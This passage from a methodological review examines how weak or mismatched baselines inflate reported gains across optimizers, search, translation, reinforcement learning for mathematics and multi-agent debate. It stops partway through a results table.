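Comparing optimizers after equal tokens ignores the extra time that some of them spend on matrix operations. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, tried 23 settings each for AdamW and Muon, then ran the best setting of each with five seeds. On language models of 18 and 34 million parameters, Muon's test loss after equal tokens was 4.8% and 7.0% lower than AdamW's, and it was lower with every seed. After equal time, AdamW's average loss over the run was 7.0% and 3.4% lower than Muon's.

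Muon processed only 38% and 47% as many tokens per second as AdamW, because the optimizer took more than half of the training time, compared with about 9% for AdamW. Most of this slowdown comes from the small batches of 4,096 tokens. Muon's matrix calculation takes the same time whatever the batch size, so with a million tokens per step it would take a much smaller share of the training time. But where Muon saves only about a tenth of the tokens, as it did at 1.2 billion parameters, even a 10% overhead would cancel the gain.

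Limited tuning also hurt Muon more than AdamW. Over these models and two image tasks, a randomly chosen setting gave an average loss 13.7% worse than the best of the 23 settings for Muon and 7.5% worse for AdamW. For the best of ten random settings, the gaps were 0.7% and 0.1%. A team that can run only one or two trials may therefore do better with AdamW, although these figures depend on which 23 settings the researchers included.

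*MONA* (2026) adds an acceleration term to Muon and, as a control, adds the same term to AdamW to see how much of the gain it explains. AdamW improved but still trailed ordinary Muon on a small mixture-of-experts model, so the term did not account for Muon's advantage.

### Muon in large training runs

Several developers of large models have adopted Muon despite its shrinking advantage at small scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2 (trained on 15.5 trillion tokens), GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. This shows that Muon is stable at that scale, but measuring its speedup would require matching runs with AdamW.

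Nvidia's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) compares Muon with AdamW at the same training budget on two mixture-of-experts models, one with 30 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens and one with 72 billion trained on 1 trillion. The researchers scaled Muon's updates to the same typical size as AdamW's and reused AdamW's learning rate. Muon's training loss was lower on both models.

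| Model | Optimizer | Tokens per batch | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Coding | Mathematics | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | AdamW | 25 million | 73.4 | 54.5 | 62.2 | 79.7 | 81.9 |
| 30 billion | Muon | 25 million | 73.7 | 58.2 | 62.2 | 82.5 | 82.4 |
| 30 billion | Muon | 75 million | 74.0 | 55.6 | 61.9 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| 72 billion | AdamW | 25 million | 74.6 | 57.5 | 59.0 | 84.0 | 82.7 |
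| 72 billion | Muon | 50 million | 74.9 | 59.6 | 63.5 | 80.8 | 83.3 |

The two runs on the 30-billion-parameter model with equal batch sizes are the cleanest comparison. Muon gained 3.7 points over AdamW on MMLU-Pro and 2.9 on mathematics, but at most half a point elsewhere. The 72-billion-parameter comparison is less well matched because Muon's run used batches twice as large and, unlike the AdamW run, increased the batch size gradually early in training. Muon gained 4.5 points on coding but lost more than 3 on mathematics. Khona and colleagues write that Muon consistently matched or outperformed AdamW on such tests, which is too strong given its mathematics loss on the larger model.

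Muon has a clearer advantage with large batches. The 30-billion-parameter model trained with Muon did about as well as the one trained with AdamW, using batches three times as large and a third as many steps. AdamW's results got worse when Khona and colleagues enlarged its batches. Larger batches shorten training even if the number of tokens stays the same, because more processors can share each step.

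Batch size may also explain why these results differ from the small speedup at 1.2 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues used about a million tokens per batch at that size, while Nvidia used at least 25 million. Wen and colleagues found that doubling AdamW's batch without changing its other settings raised its loss from 2.905 to 2.928, and quadrupling it raised the loss to 2.985. In *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), researchers at Essential AI found that on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, the ratio of AdamW's token use to Muon's held steady or grew with batch size. Wen and colleagues put that ratio at only 1.1 to 1.2.

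Wen and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results. With their published constants, it predicts a loss of 2.573 for Muon and 2.571 for AdamW at 7 billion parameters and the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. This difference is smaller than the formula's typical errors of 0.005 for Muon and 0.003 for AdamW. With eight times as much data, the formula predicts a lower loss for Muon, 2.472 against 2.479. The small-model results therefore do not rule out the gains that Nvidia measured. It is still unclear how large a speedup those gains represent, because Khona and colleagues compared losses after equal numbers of tokens and did not tune the learning rate separately for each optimizer.

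## Testing whether a gain adds to a strong baseline

Comparing two optimizers or architectures shows which is better, but a developer who already has a good system usually wants to know whether a new method would improve it. A gain is additive if the method improves a strong system by about as much as a weak one. Many published gains are not additive, often because the strong system already corrects the same errors as the new method.

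Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search engine fails on 40 of 100 queries, and that in 15 of these the relevant documents use different words from the query. Technique A adds related words to the query and fixes 10 of the 15. Technique B compares word vectors and, used without A, fixes 9. An engine that already uses A has only 5 of these failures left, so if B again fixes 60%, it gains 3 queries instead of 9. B may also disturb rankings that A had got right. If B had addressed a different weakness, such as misspelled queries, it could have kept most of its gain. Combined techniques therefore usually gain less than the sum of their separate gains.

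### A decade of search results

Researchers noticed this problem early in document search, where a system ranks documents by relevance to a query. Their standard tests come from TREC, an annual evaluation that supplies documents, queries and human judgments of relevance. The usual score is average precision (AP). For each relevant document, it takes the share of relevant documents among the results down to and including that document, then averages these shares. If a query has two relevant documents and a system ranks them first and fourth, the AP is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. Researchers then average AP over all queries.

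Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, collected the results on TREC data from two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. Dozens of papers reported improvements, many of them statistically significant, but there was little evidence that search had improved over the decade. Baselines often scored below the median system in the original TREC evaluation. In a companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues counted 108 papers that used 83 different test collections, many of them subsets or combinations of others, which made results hard to compare. On one standard collection, the free search engine Terrier beat all but four of the results published since its release in 2005. In each paper, the researchers had added their technique to a weak baseline of their own rather than to the best earlier result, so the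 gains did not accumulate.

*Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) showed that readers had taken the 2009 study's finding too far. The study's plots mixed systems that searched with a few keywords with systems that used TREC's longer descriptions of what the user wanted. Among the keyword systems alone, published results beat TREC's best score more than once on every collection, and on two collections most of them did. Search had therefore improved somewhat, although many baselines were still weak.

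The 2009 study had also switched common techniques on and off in a single search engine. Gains were additive on average, but the benefit of each technique depended on which others were on. Kharazmi and colleagues tested newer techniques on many more systems. They applied nine diversification methods to 71 sets of search results that teams had submitted to TREC. Diversification reorders results to cover different aspects of a query. They sorted the original results into three levels by score. The table shows how often three of the methods made a significant difference.

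| Method | Weak systems improved | Medium systems improved | Strong systems improved | Strong systems made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IASelect, with TREC's own list of aspects | 95% | 69% | 30% | 0% |
| xQuADRel, with aspects from a web directory | 21% | 2% | 0% | 80% |
| FLA, with no list of aspects | 42% | 17% | 0% | 20% |

Kharazmi and colleagues checked whether the strong systems had room to improve. Using the human judgments to put each system's top 100 documents in the best possible order raised scores by 24% on average over the diversified results. Regression toward the mean may explain some of the harm, because the researchers sorted the systems by the same scores they used to measure the gains, and a system that ranked high partly by luck is easier to make worse. There were also only ten strong systems. But a second experiment, which tested 30 other systems on searching social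 media posts, gave a similar pattern.

### Neural search against tuned keyword search

By 2018 many researchers were replacing keyword search with neural networks. In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (December 2018), Lin took two recent papers as examples and asked whether their models beat a well-tuned older method. Both papers had reported scores on Robust04, a TREC collection of about half a million news articles and 250 queries.

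Lin's baseline combined BM25 and RM3. BM25 ranks documents by how often they contain the query's words, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for document length. RM3 treats the top results as relevant, adds some of their typical words to the query and searches again. Lin tuned both over a grid of settings and split the queries into training and test sets the same way each paper did.

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 |
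|---|---|---|
| Paper's own best baseline | 0.2865 | 0.250 |
| Paper's best neural model | 0.2971 | 0.272 |
| BM25 with RM3, tuned by Lin | 0.2973 | 0.2956 |

Paper 1's reported gain of 0.011 disappeared, and Paper 2's gain of 0.022 became a deficit of 0.024. Lin chose the two papers to illustrate a problem, so they do not show how common it was. Paper 2 ran its main experiments on another collection and aimed mostly to improve on earlier neural models. Lin limited the argument to research without logs of user behavior, and accepted that search companies could get large gains by training on such logs.

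Yang, Lu and colleagues then checked how common the problem was in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019). They found 109 papers with usable scores on Robust04, which showed no upward trend from 2005 onward. A third of the papers used a baseline that scored below TREC's median system, and in 60% even the best result was below RM3 with its default settings. The highest score, 0.3686, was reported in 2009 for a method that merged several rankings.

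They also tested additivity directly. Five neural models rescored the documents that tuned RM3 had found, and the final score was a weighted average of the neural and RM3 scores. Each column uses one of the two papers' divisions of the queries.

| System | Two-fold division | Five-fold division |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 with RM3 | 0.2987 | 0.3033 |
| + DSSM | 0.2993 | 0.3026 |
| + CDSSM | 0.2988 | 0.2995 |
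| + DRMM | 0.3126 | 0.3152 |
| + KNRM | 0.3033 | 0.3036 |
| + DUET | 0.3021 | 0.3051 |

Only DRMM's improvement was statistically significant, and it remained so after a Bonferroni correction. DRMM's developers had reported a gain of 0.024 over plain BM25. Its gain over the stronger baseline was 0.012 to 0.014, roughly half as large, although the two experiments used different code.

DRMM mainly measures how closely a document's words match each query word, while most of the other models are designed to match meaning. Yang and colleagues suggest that Robust04 has too few judged queries to train a model of meaning. The other models may also add little because RM3 already brings in related words. The researchers used one public implementation of the five models, so poor code could also have contributed. But in 2020 another team, using different implementations and more neural models, again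 found that most could not beat tuned keyword search on Robust04.

### How pretrained Transformers changed the verdict

Within months, the same kind of test gave a different result for BERT. Yang, Zhang and Lin (2019), in *Simple Applications of BERT for Ad Hoc Document Retrieval*, added BERT to the same tuned baseline. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at once, so they scored each sentence separately and combined the three highest sentence scores with the RM3 score. AP rose by 0.0245, from 0.3033 to 0.3278, about twice DRMM's gain.

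The gain does not measure the effect of BERT's architecture alone. DRMM learned relevance only from the Robust04 judgments, whereas BERT was pretrained and then trained further on labeled social media posts. Training BERT on question-answering data instead of the posts gave at most 0.3102, so the choice of task data accounted for most of the gain.

The improvement was even larger on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages with real Bing queries. Systems are scored by the average of 1/rank of the first relevant passage, counting only the top ten results. Plain BM25 scored 0.165, and the best system before BERT scored 0.281. In January 2019, less than a week after that result, Nogueira and Cho reached 0.359 with BERT. The many training examples in MS MARCO also contributed, because a BERT ranker trained on only a few thousand examples can do worse than BM25.

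In *The neural hype, justified!*, in the December 2019 issue of the same newsletter, Lin withdrew the criticism of neural search. The case for strong baselines still stands, since BERT had shown its gain on top of the tuned baseline from Lin's critique. In its first test on Robust04, BERT still scored below the 0.3686 from 2009. Later in 2019, *Cross-Domain Modeling of Sentence-Level Evidence for Document Retrieval*, by Akkalyoncu Yilmaz, Yang and colleagues, reported state-of-the-art results on three collections with BERT-based models.

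BERT also reduced the value of the older techniques. On a 2019 TREC collection of web passages, adding RM3 to BM25 raised AP by 0.038. When BERT reranked the results with and without RM3, the gain from RM3 was only 0.023. Testing RM3 on BM25 alone would therefore overstate its value to a system that reranks with BERT by more than half.

### Translation techniques on a stronger system

Machine translation had a similar problem. Denkowski and Neubig started from a typical 2017 system, a recurrent network that knew only the 50,000 most common words in each language. They made it stronger with three techniques:

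- They trained with Adam, the forerunner of AdamW, until the model stopped improving, then halved the learning rate and restarted from the best point.
- They split rare words into common pieces, so that the system could handle words outside a fixed list.
- They trained three models independently and averaged their predictions for each word, which makes an ensemble.

Together these raised BLEU by 3.9 to 5.6 points, depending on the language pair. Denkowski and Neubig then added four published extensions to the plain system and to the stronger ones. The extensions were dropout; lexicon bias, which adds scores from a translation dictionary learned from the same data; pre-translation, which gives the network an older system's translation as extra input; and bootstrapping, which adds matching phrases to the training data. The table shows the change in BLEU from each.

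| Extension | English–French, plain | Stronger single model | Ensemble | Czech–English, plain | Stronger single model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | +0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Lexicon bias | +0.6 | 0.0 | −0.2 | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Pre-translation | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.7 | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Bootstrapping | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.7 |

The plain system for pre-translation already split words into pieces, because the method would otherwise have needed too large a vocabulary. All four extensions helped the plain systems, but only bootstrapping helped both the French and Czech ensembles, and its gain on French was 0.1. Denkowski and Neubig stress the lost gains, but three of the four extensions still helped the Czech ensemble. The Czech training set was about half the size of the French one, and dropout is most useful when data are scarce.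 Each ensemble score comes from one combination of three models, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 may be noise.

On Czech, better training removed the gain from lexicon bias, while word-splitting hardly changed it, even though lexicon bias and word-splitting both help with rare words. Lexicon bias gained 0.5 without either change and 0.4 with word-splitting alone, but lost 0.4 with improved training alone. Denkowski and Neubig explain that a poorly trained network benefits from the dictionary's suggestions, but a well-trained one can be more accurate than the dictionary.

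Pre-translation failed because it gave every member of the ensemble the same draft translation. This made the members more alike, and an ensemble works best when its members make different mistakes. Ensembling raised the French baseline by 2.5 points but the pre-translation system by only 1.7.

### Architecture and training as separate causes

A new architecture can also get credit for gains that come from techniques introduced with it. The Transformer had overtaken recurrent translation models by 2018, but its developers had also introduced or adopted several techniques that recurrent models could use. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) added many of these to a recurrent model, including layer normalization, attention with several heads, and label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions.

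The upgraded recurrent model beat Google's earlier recurrent system by about 2 BLEU points on English to French and nearly 4 on English to German. It also beat the Transformer by less than a point on each language pair. The Transformer's published lead over recurrent models is therefore not evidence that removing recurrence improves translation, because a recurrent model with the same techniques did at least as well.

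The experiment only partly separates architecture from training. Label smoothing is part of the training recipe, but layer normalization and multi-head attention changed the upgraded model's architecture. Chen, Firat and colleagues also built hybrids of recurrent and Transformer parts, which improved on the upgraded recurrent model. Architecture therefore still mattered, but much less than the original comparison had suggested.

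### Negative results that go out of date

A finding that a method fails also depends on which system researchers tested. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that NLP researchers often cite old failures as if they applied to current systems. One example is a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who automatically inserted distracting sentences into the passages of a reading-comprehension test. The additions misled many of the best systems of the time but not people. The best system they tested fell from an F1 score of 81 to 39 on the harder of two altered test sets. By 2019, XLNet scored 89 on the original test and 69 on that altered set. Later papers nevertheless cited the 2017 result as evidence about deep learning in general.

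XLNet still lost 20 points on the altered passages, so the weakness remained. Bowman objects to quoting the size of the old failure without naming the system. BERT, for instance, did slightly worse than chance on a small test of commonsense reasoning, while the later model DeBERTa scored 96%.

Bowman also took a random sample of ten pretrained-model analyses from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. The sample is small, and a similar check of a conference later that year found a median delay of about two years instead of nearly three. The delay arises because careful analysis takes time and researchers prefer models on which they can reproduce known effects. They also tend to retest successes on each new generation of models, but often do not retest failures.

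Lin's 2018 criticism also fairly described the neural search models of that year, but within weeks BERT made it misleading as a general statement about neural search.

### Running the test

Researchers can test whether a gain holds on a strong baseline by adding the new method to the best available system and measuring again. They should first reproduce that system's score, then tune it with and without the new method on equal budgets. The difference in scores also has to be larger than the measurement noise. Reporting the gain on a plain system as well helps readers see how much of it overlaps with existing techniques.

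Some of the best systems are closed or too expensive to retrain, but testing on many weak systems is a poor substitute. Kharazmi and colleagues found that even when a method improved at least three quarters of the weak systems, researchers could be fairly confident only that it would not harm a strong one. It is better to test on the strongest open system, ideally alongside a weaker one to show whether the gain is smaller on the stronger system.

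A method that adds nothing to a strong baseline may still be a useful replacement if it does the same job as an existing technique with less computation or memory. Researchers can test this by replacing that technique with the new method and comparing the computation and memory each version needs to reach the same accuracy. When a method adds no gain, researchers should name the baseline and report how far it was from the best system of its time, so that others know when to repeat the test.

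## Reinforcement learning gains measured from the wrong starting score

In 2025 several widely read papers reported that further training with reinforcement learning made small language models far better at mathematics, in some cases with random rewards or a single training problem. The baseline in these papers is the same model before the extra training, so the pretrained weights match automatically. The comparison can still go wrong if researchers test the baseline under conditions that understate its ability.

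### How the training works

The standard method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses problems whose answers a program can check. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to one problem.
2. A program looks for the final answer in each solution and compares it with the correct one.
3. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

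GRPO, a popular algorithm of this kind, takes the average over the solutions to that one problem. If two of eight solutions are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct solution counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25.

A correct answer gets no reward if the grading program cannot find it, so training also teaches the model to state its answer in the expected form. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, often fail to do this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model solves 65 of 100 problems but states only 50 of the answers in a form that the program recognizes. After training, it solves 67 and states them all properly. The paper reports a gain of 17 points, but only 2 of them come from better mathematics. A developer could have gained the other 15 with a better prompt or a more tolerant program.

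### Settings that lower the starting score

| Setting | How it can lower the starting score |
|---|---|
| Prompt format | The prompt lacks the markers, instructions or worked examples that the model needs to recognize the task |
| Answer parsing | The program misses a correct answer in an unexpected form |
| Temperature | The value suits the trained model but not the untrained one |
| Output length | The limit cuts off a solution before the answer |
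| Number of attempts | The trained model gets several tries and the untrained model gets one |

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The program divides the model's scores for the possible next tokens by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A token that is 3 times as likely as another at a temperature of 1 becomes 9 times as likely at 0.5, and at 0 the model always takes the most likely token.

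Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much evaluation settings change a score. They tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on three sets of competition mathematics problems: AIME 2024 (30 problems), AMC 2023 (40) and MATH500 (500). Varying the temperature between 0 and 1 changed a model's accuracy by up to 15 points, and varying top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens, changed it by up to 8. Running the same model on different computing clusters changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. Shorter output limits and missing chat markers also lowered scores. Two common evaluation programs gave one model scores of 22.2 and 17.7 on AIME 2024, but they agreed exactly on another model.

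Hochlehnert and colleagues list published evaluations that used temperatures from 0 to 1, output limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and 1 to 64 attempts per problem.

Averaging over many attempts makes a score steadier without raising it on average. Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, a measure called pass@k, does raise it. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance over k tries is

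pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a recurring pattern in which researchers report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, for a trained model but give the untrained one far fewer attempts. Extra attempts raise the score even without training, since a model that succeeds 30% of the time on one try succeeds 83% of the time within five.

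### Seven popular papers

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) examined seven such papers, each with 50,000 to 500,000 views on the social network X. The papers all trained Qwen models, so the comparison set their starting scores against official scores from Qwen's developers and standardized scores such as those of Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers had substantially understated the starting score, and in several the trained model did worse than the original model did when measured properly.

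The table shows MATH500 scores for two of the seven papers. *Spurious Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, and the other paper trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single example. Each *Spurious Rewards* score after training is the reported starting score plus the reported gain.

| Training | Start, as reported | Start, measured by Hochlehnert and colleagues | Start, measured by Tu and colleagues | After training |
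|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for correct answers | 49.4 | 64.3 | 67.7 | 78.2 |
| Random rewards | 49.4 | 64.3 | 67.7 | 70.8 |
| Rewards for answer format only | 49.4 | 64.3 | 67.7 | 65.8 |
| One training example (1.5B model) | 36.0 | 51.7 | 66.7 | 73.6 |

Measured from starting scores of 64.3 and 67.7, the reported 21.4-point gain from random rewards shrinks to 6.5 and 3.1 points. The reported 16.4-point gain from rewarding only the format becomes a gain of 1.5 points and a loss of 1.9, both within the error expected from 500 problems. Rewarding correct answers did better, with gains of 13.9 and 10.5 points compared with the reported 28.8. The reported single-example gain of 37.6 points falls to 21.9 or 6.9, depending on the starting score measured for that experiment.

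Arithmetic alone can expose some low baselines. *Confidence Is All You Need* (Li, Skripkin and colleagues, 2025), which is not one of the seven papers, used the model's own confidence as the reward and reported a gain of 49.4 points on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Scores cannot exceed 100, so the model must have started at 50.6 or lower. A model that started at 64.3 could gain at most 35.7 points.

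### Whether a better setup would raise the trained scores too

A reasonable objection to this correction is that it compares a starting score from one research group's setup with a trained score from another's. If a better setup raised both scores by 15 points, the gain would be unchanged. Testing this directly requires the trained weights, and Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to release weights and individual model outputs in future.

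Two groups measured the same models on MATH500, which gives a partial answer. The instruction-tuned models in the table are versions that Qwen itself trained further to follow instructions, and Oat-Zero is a reinforcement learning method.

| Model | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 51.7 | 66.7 | 15.0 |
| 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 74.7 | 74.8 | 0.1 |
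| 1.5B, Oat-Zero | 73.5 | 74.2 | 0.7 |
| 7B, untrained | 64.3 | 67.7 | 3.4 |
| 7B, instruction-tuned | 82.9 | 83.2 | 0.3 |
| 7B, Oat-Zero | 79.4 | 79.2 | −0.2 |

The change of setup changed the untrained models' scores by 3 to 15 points and the trained models' scores by less than 1. This supports the critics by suggesting that a better setup mostly helps a model that has not yet learned to answer in the expected way. It also shows that careful researchers can disagree about the correct starting score. Oat-Zero's gain on the small model is 21.8 points by one measurement and 7.5 by the other. For a claim that training improved the model's reasoning, the higher starting score is the better baseline, since the model reached it without any training.

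### The reply from the Spurious Rewards team

In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team tested several prompts and reported that its results held across them. The team also found that the untrained model was extremely sensitive to the prompt's wording. Meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as training with random rewards did. The sentence "Let's solve this using Python" added 15.0 points, and 24.2 on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Hochlehnert and colleagues also saw a gain from the placeholder text, but a smaller one.

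The team had presented the result as a reason to be cautious about reported improvements, not as evidence that random rewards teach mathematics, and had found no such gains in Llama or OLMo models. It attributes the Qwen gains to a bias in GRPO that strengthens whatever a model already tends to do, even when the rewards carry no information. The Qwen models tend to write out solutions as Python code without running it. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the paper, wrote in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that random-reward training raised the share of such answers from about 65% to over 90%, and that accuracy rose with it.

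The two sides therefore agree that training with random rewards mostly draws out an ability the model already had, and that a prompt can draw out much of it too. In *Spurious Rewards*, a review of the paper, Graphcore Research accepts the higher starting score but points out that some of the gain remains. In the paper, rewards for correct answers also beat random rewards by 7.4 points in the same setup, a difference that does not depend on the starting score.

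### Trained models under a standard protocol

Hochlehnert and colleagues used weights released by other researchers to test models before and after training in one setup. They averaged ten runs on the small test sets and three on the larger ones, and compared each trained model with its own starting model problem by problem. Tu and colleagues ran a similar check with 32 separate attempts per problem and the same answer-checking program throughout. Both checks included models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small Qwen model that the company DeepSeek had trained on written reasoning from its much larger model R1.

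| AIME 2024 accuracy | Reported | Hochlehnert and colleagues (start 28.7) | Tu and colleagues (start 31.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning | 48.1 | 48.3 | 45.6 |

Open-RS3's reported score was about 16 points above its starting model's, but neither group found a gain larger than 1 point, and Tu and colleagues measured a score slightly below the starting model's. Nemotron still gained 14 to 20 points when retested. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested 12 reinforcement-learning variants of the starting model. Four scored significantly higher than the starting model on at least three of six mathematics tests, and only Nemotron did so on all six. Two of the 12 were trained mainly to give shorter answers, so they would not be expected to gain accuracy.

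Six of the 14 reported results that Tu and colleagues re-measured came out higher under the standard protocol. For example, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with the DAPO method scored 51.6 on AIME 2024, against a published 50.0. They warn that some of the published figures use different metrics, so the differences show how much scores depend on the evaluation and are not all errors.

Models that started from a base without instruction tuning gained more. On MATH500, three reinforcement learning methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3 to between 76.5 and 79.4, all significant gains. But Qwen's instruction-tuned version of the same base scored 82.9. A paper that compares its trained model only with the base can therefore report a large, real gain even when that model scores below one trained with an older method.

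Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, is more reliable than reinforcement learning. That is good practical advice for choosing between the released models. But their comparison of the training methods is poorly matched, because the supervised models learned from solutions written by stronger models, while most of the reinforcement learning methods used only the correct answers.

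### Problems the model may have seen before

Tu and colleagues also tested whether the Qwen models had memorized the tests. They showed a model only the first part of each problem, let it write the rest and checked its final answer. With 80% of each MATH500 problem visible, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 58.0% correctly and a small Llama model 2.8%. The same Qwen model scored zero on AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's release.

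The zero is weak evidence, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves only 6.6% of the AIME 2025 problems even when it sees the full text. A skilled model can also sometimes guess how a familiar kind of problem will end. The tests with less text are more convincing. After seeing only 40% of each problem, the base version of Qwen3-14B gave the right answer to 30.2% of MATH500 and to 5 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are rare. Tu and colleagues also measured how well each model reconstructed the missing text of factual questions, and the Qwen models had no consistent advantage over Llama.

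Leaked problems help the model both before and after training, so they need not inflate the gain, but they do when training makes the model more likely to produce memorized solutions. Hochlehnert and colleagues found a pattern that fits this. Two reinforcement learning methods, LIMR and Oat-Zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by 10.0 and 7.3 points, but changed its score on AIME 2025 by −0.9 and +0.1. The researchers call this overfitting and describe the AIME 2024 gains as significant, but their results table marks neither as significant, so the pattern is only suggestive.

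### When the surprising claims hold

A model that has memorized the problems is an extreme case of one that can already do the task. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether such existing ability explains the odder findings about reinforcement learning. They tested claims that one training example can match a whole dataset, that rewards need not be accurate, and that training only on wrong answers can match or beat more elaborate reward methods. Across several model families and kinds of task, they measured each model's pass@k on each task before reinforcement learning.

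Many of these claims held only where the untrained model already had a high pass@k. Where it rarely found the right answer in any attempt, the same techniques helped little, while standard reinforcement learning still worked. This fits the results for Qwen on MATH500. If a model gets the right answer in some attempts, almost any training that strengthens its usual approach may make that answer more frequent. A model that almost never gets it needs rewards based on whether each attempt was right.

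Researchers can use this result to check whether a new kind of reward deserves credit for a gain. They can measure how often the untrained model succeeds within several attempts, and repeat the experiment on a task where that model usually fails.

### Gains that remain

Several gains are too large for measurement to explain. The table shows accuracy before and after reinforcement learning in the standardized tests by Tu and colleagues (paper revised in 2026).

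| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 31.2 → 38.5 | 24.1 → 30.5 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B (v1) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 31.2 → 45.6 | 24.1 → 33.9 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 53.2 → 66.9 | 39.0 → 51.2 |
| Polaris-4B, reasoning mode | Qwen3-4B, reasoning mode | 72.4 → 79.9 | 62.6 → 77.7 |
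| DAPO-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 15.6 → 51.6 | 9.2 → 37.0 |

All five models also improved on AIME 2025, so memorized answers to the 2024 problems cannot fully explain the gains. Each test has only 30 problems, and Tu and colleagues estimate that seeds and decoding settings alone can move a score by 3 to 5 points. DeepScaleR's gains of about 7 points are therefore less certain than the others, although Hochlehnert and colleagues also found its AIME 2025 gain significant.

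Part of a gain can come from longer answers, which take more compute to generate. On AIME 2024, Polaris-4B's median answer had about 28,400 tokens, compared with 14,800 for its starting model. DeepScaleR improved while its median answer shrank from 16,400 tokens to 9,800.

DAPO's gain is the largest, and a better prompt is unlikely to account for it, because Qwen's instruction-tuned model, built on the same base, scored only 17.2 on AIME 2024 and 14.2 on AIME 2025. But the gain depends on the test. On the MATH problems, DAPO raised the base model's score from 76.5 to 80.7, still below the instruction-tuned model's 83.2.

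Mathematics scores can also miss losses on other tasks. Tu and colleagues compared pairs of models on factual questions, separating the questions that both models tried to answer from those that only one did. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B left 1,136 questions unanswered, while a version trained by reinforcement learning for reasoning left 103. On the questions that both attempted, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10.0%, and the reasoning version's confidence matched its accuracy less well. DeepSeek's much larger R1 also left fewer questions unanswered than the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3 (81 instead of 480), but its accuracy on the shared questions was higher, at 34.6% compared with 27.5%.

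## Matching computation at answer time

A system can also score higher because it spends more computation on each question. Multi-agent systems do this by design. They run several instances of a model, called agents, which read each other's answers before the system settles on one. The best-known form, debate, works as follows:

1. Each of K agents answers the question separately. Random sampling makes their answers differ.
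2. Each agent reads the other agents' answers and writes a new one.
3. The agents repeat step 2 until each has answered T times.
4. The system returns the most common final answer.

Developers often compare a multi-agent system with a single answer from one model. Five agents that each answer twice make ten model calls, while the baseline makes one, so a higher score may come from the agents' communication or from the extra tries.

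Self-consistency is the natural matched baseline. It samples several answers from one model and returns the most common, which gives the model extra tries without any communication. Unlike pass@k, it allows only one final answer. Voting alone can raise accuracy. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time and its tries are independent, a vote over five tries is right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers this to 32%. On questions with many possible answers, the right one can win with well under half of the votes if the wrong answers are scattered.

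### A gain that becomes a deficit

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested debate among five agents, using two small models on seven benchmarks that ranged from arithmetic to medical questions. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a paper on fair comparisons for multi-agent systems, averaged the *Debate or Vote* results over the 14 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Average |
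|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
| Debate, five agents | 73.8 | 69.3 | 71.5 |
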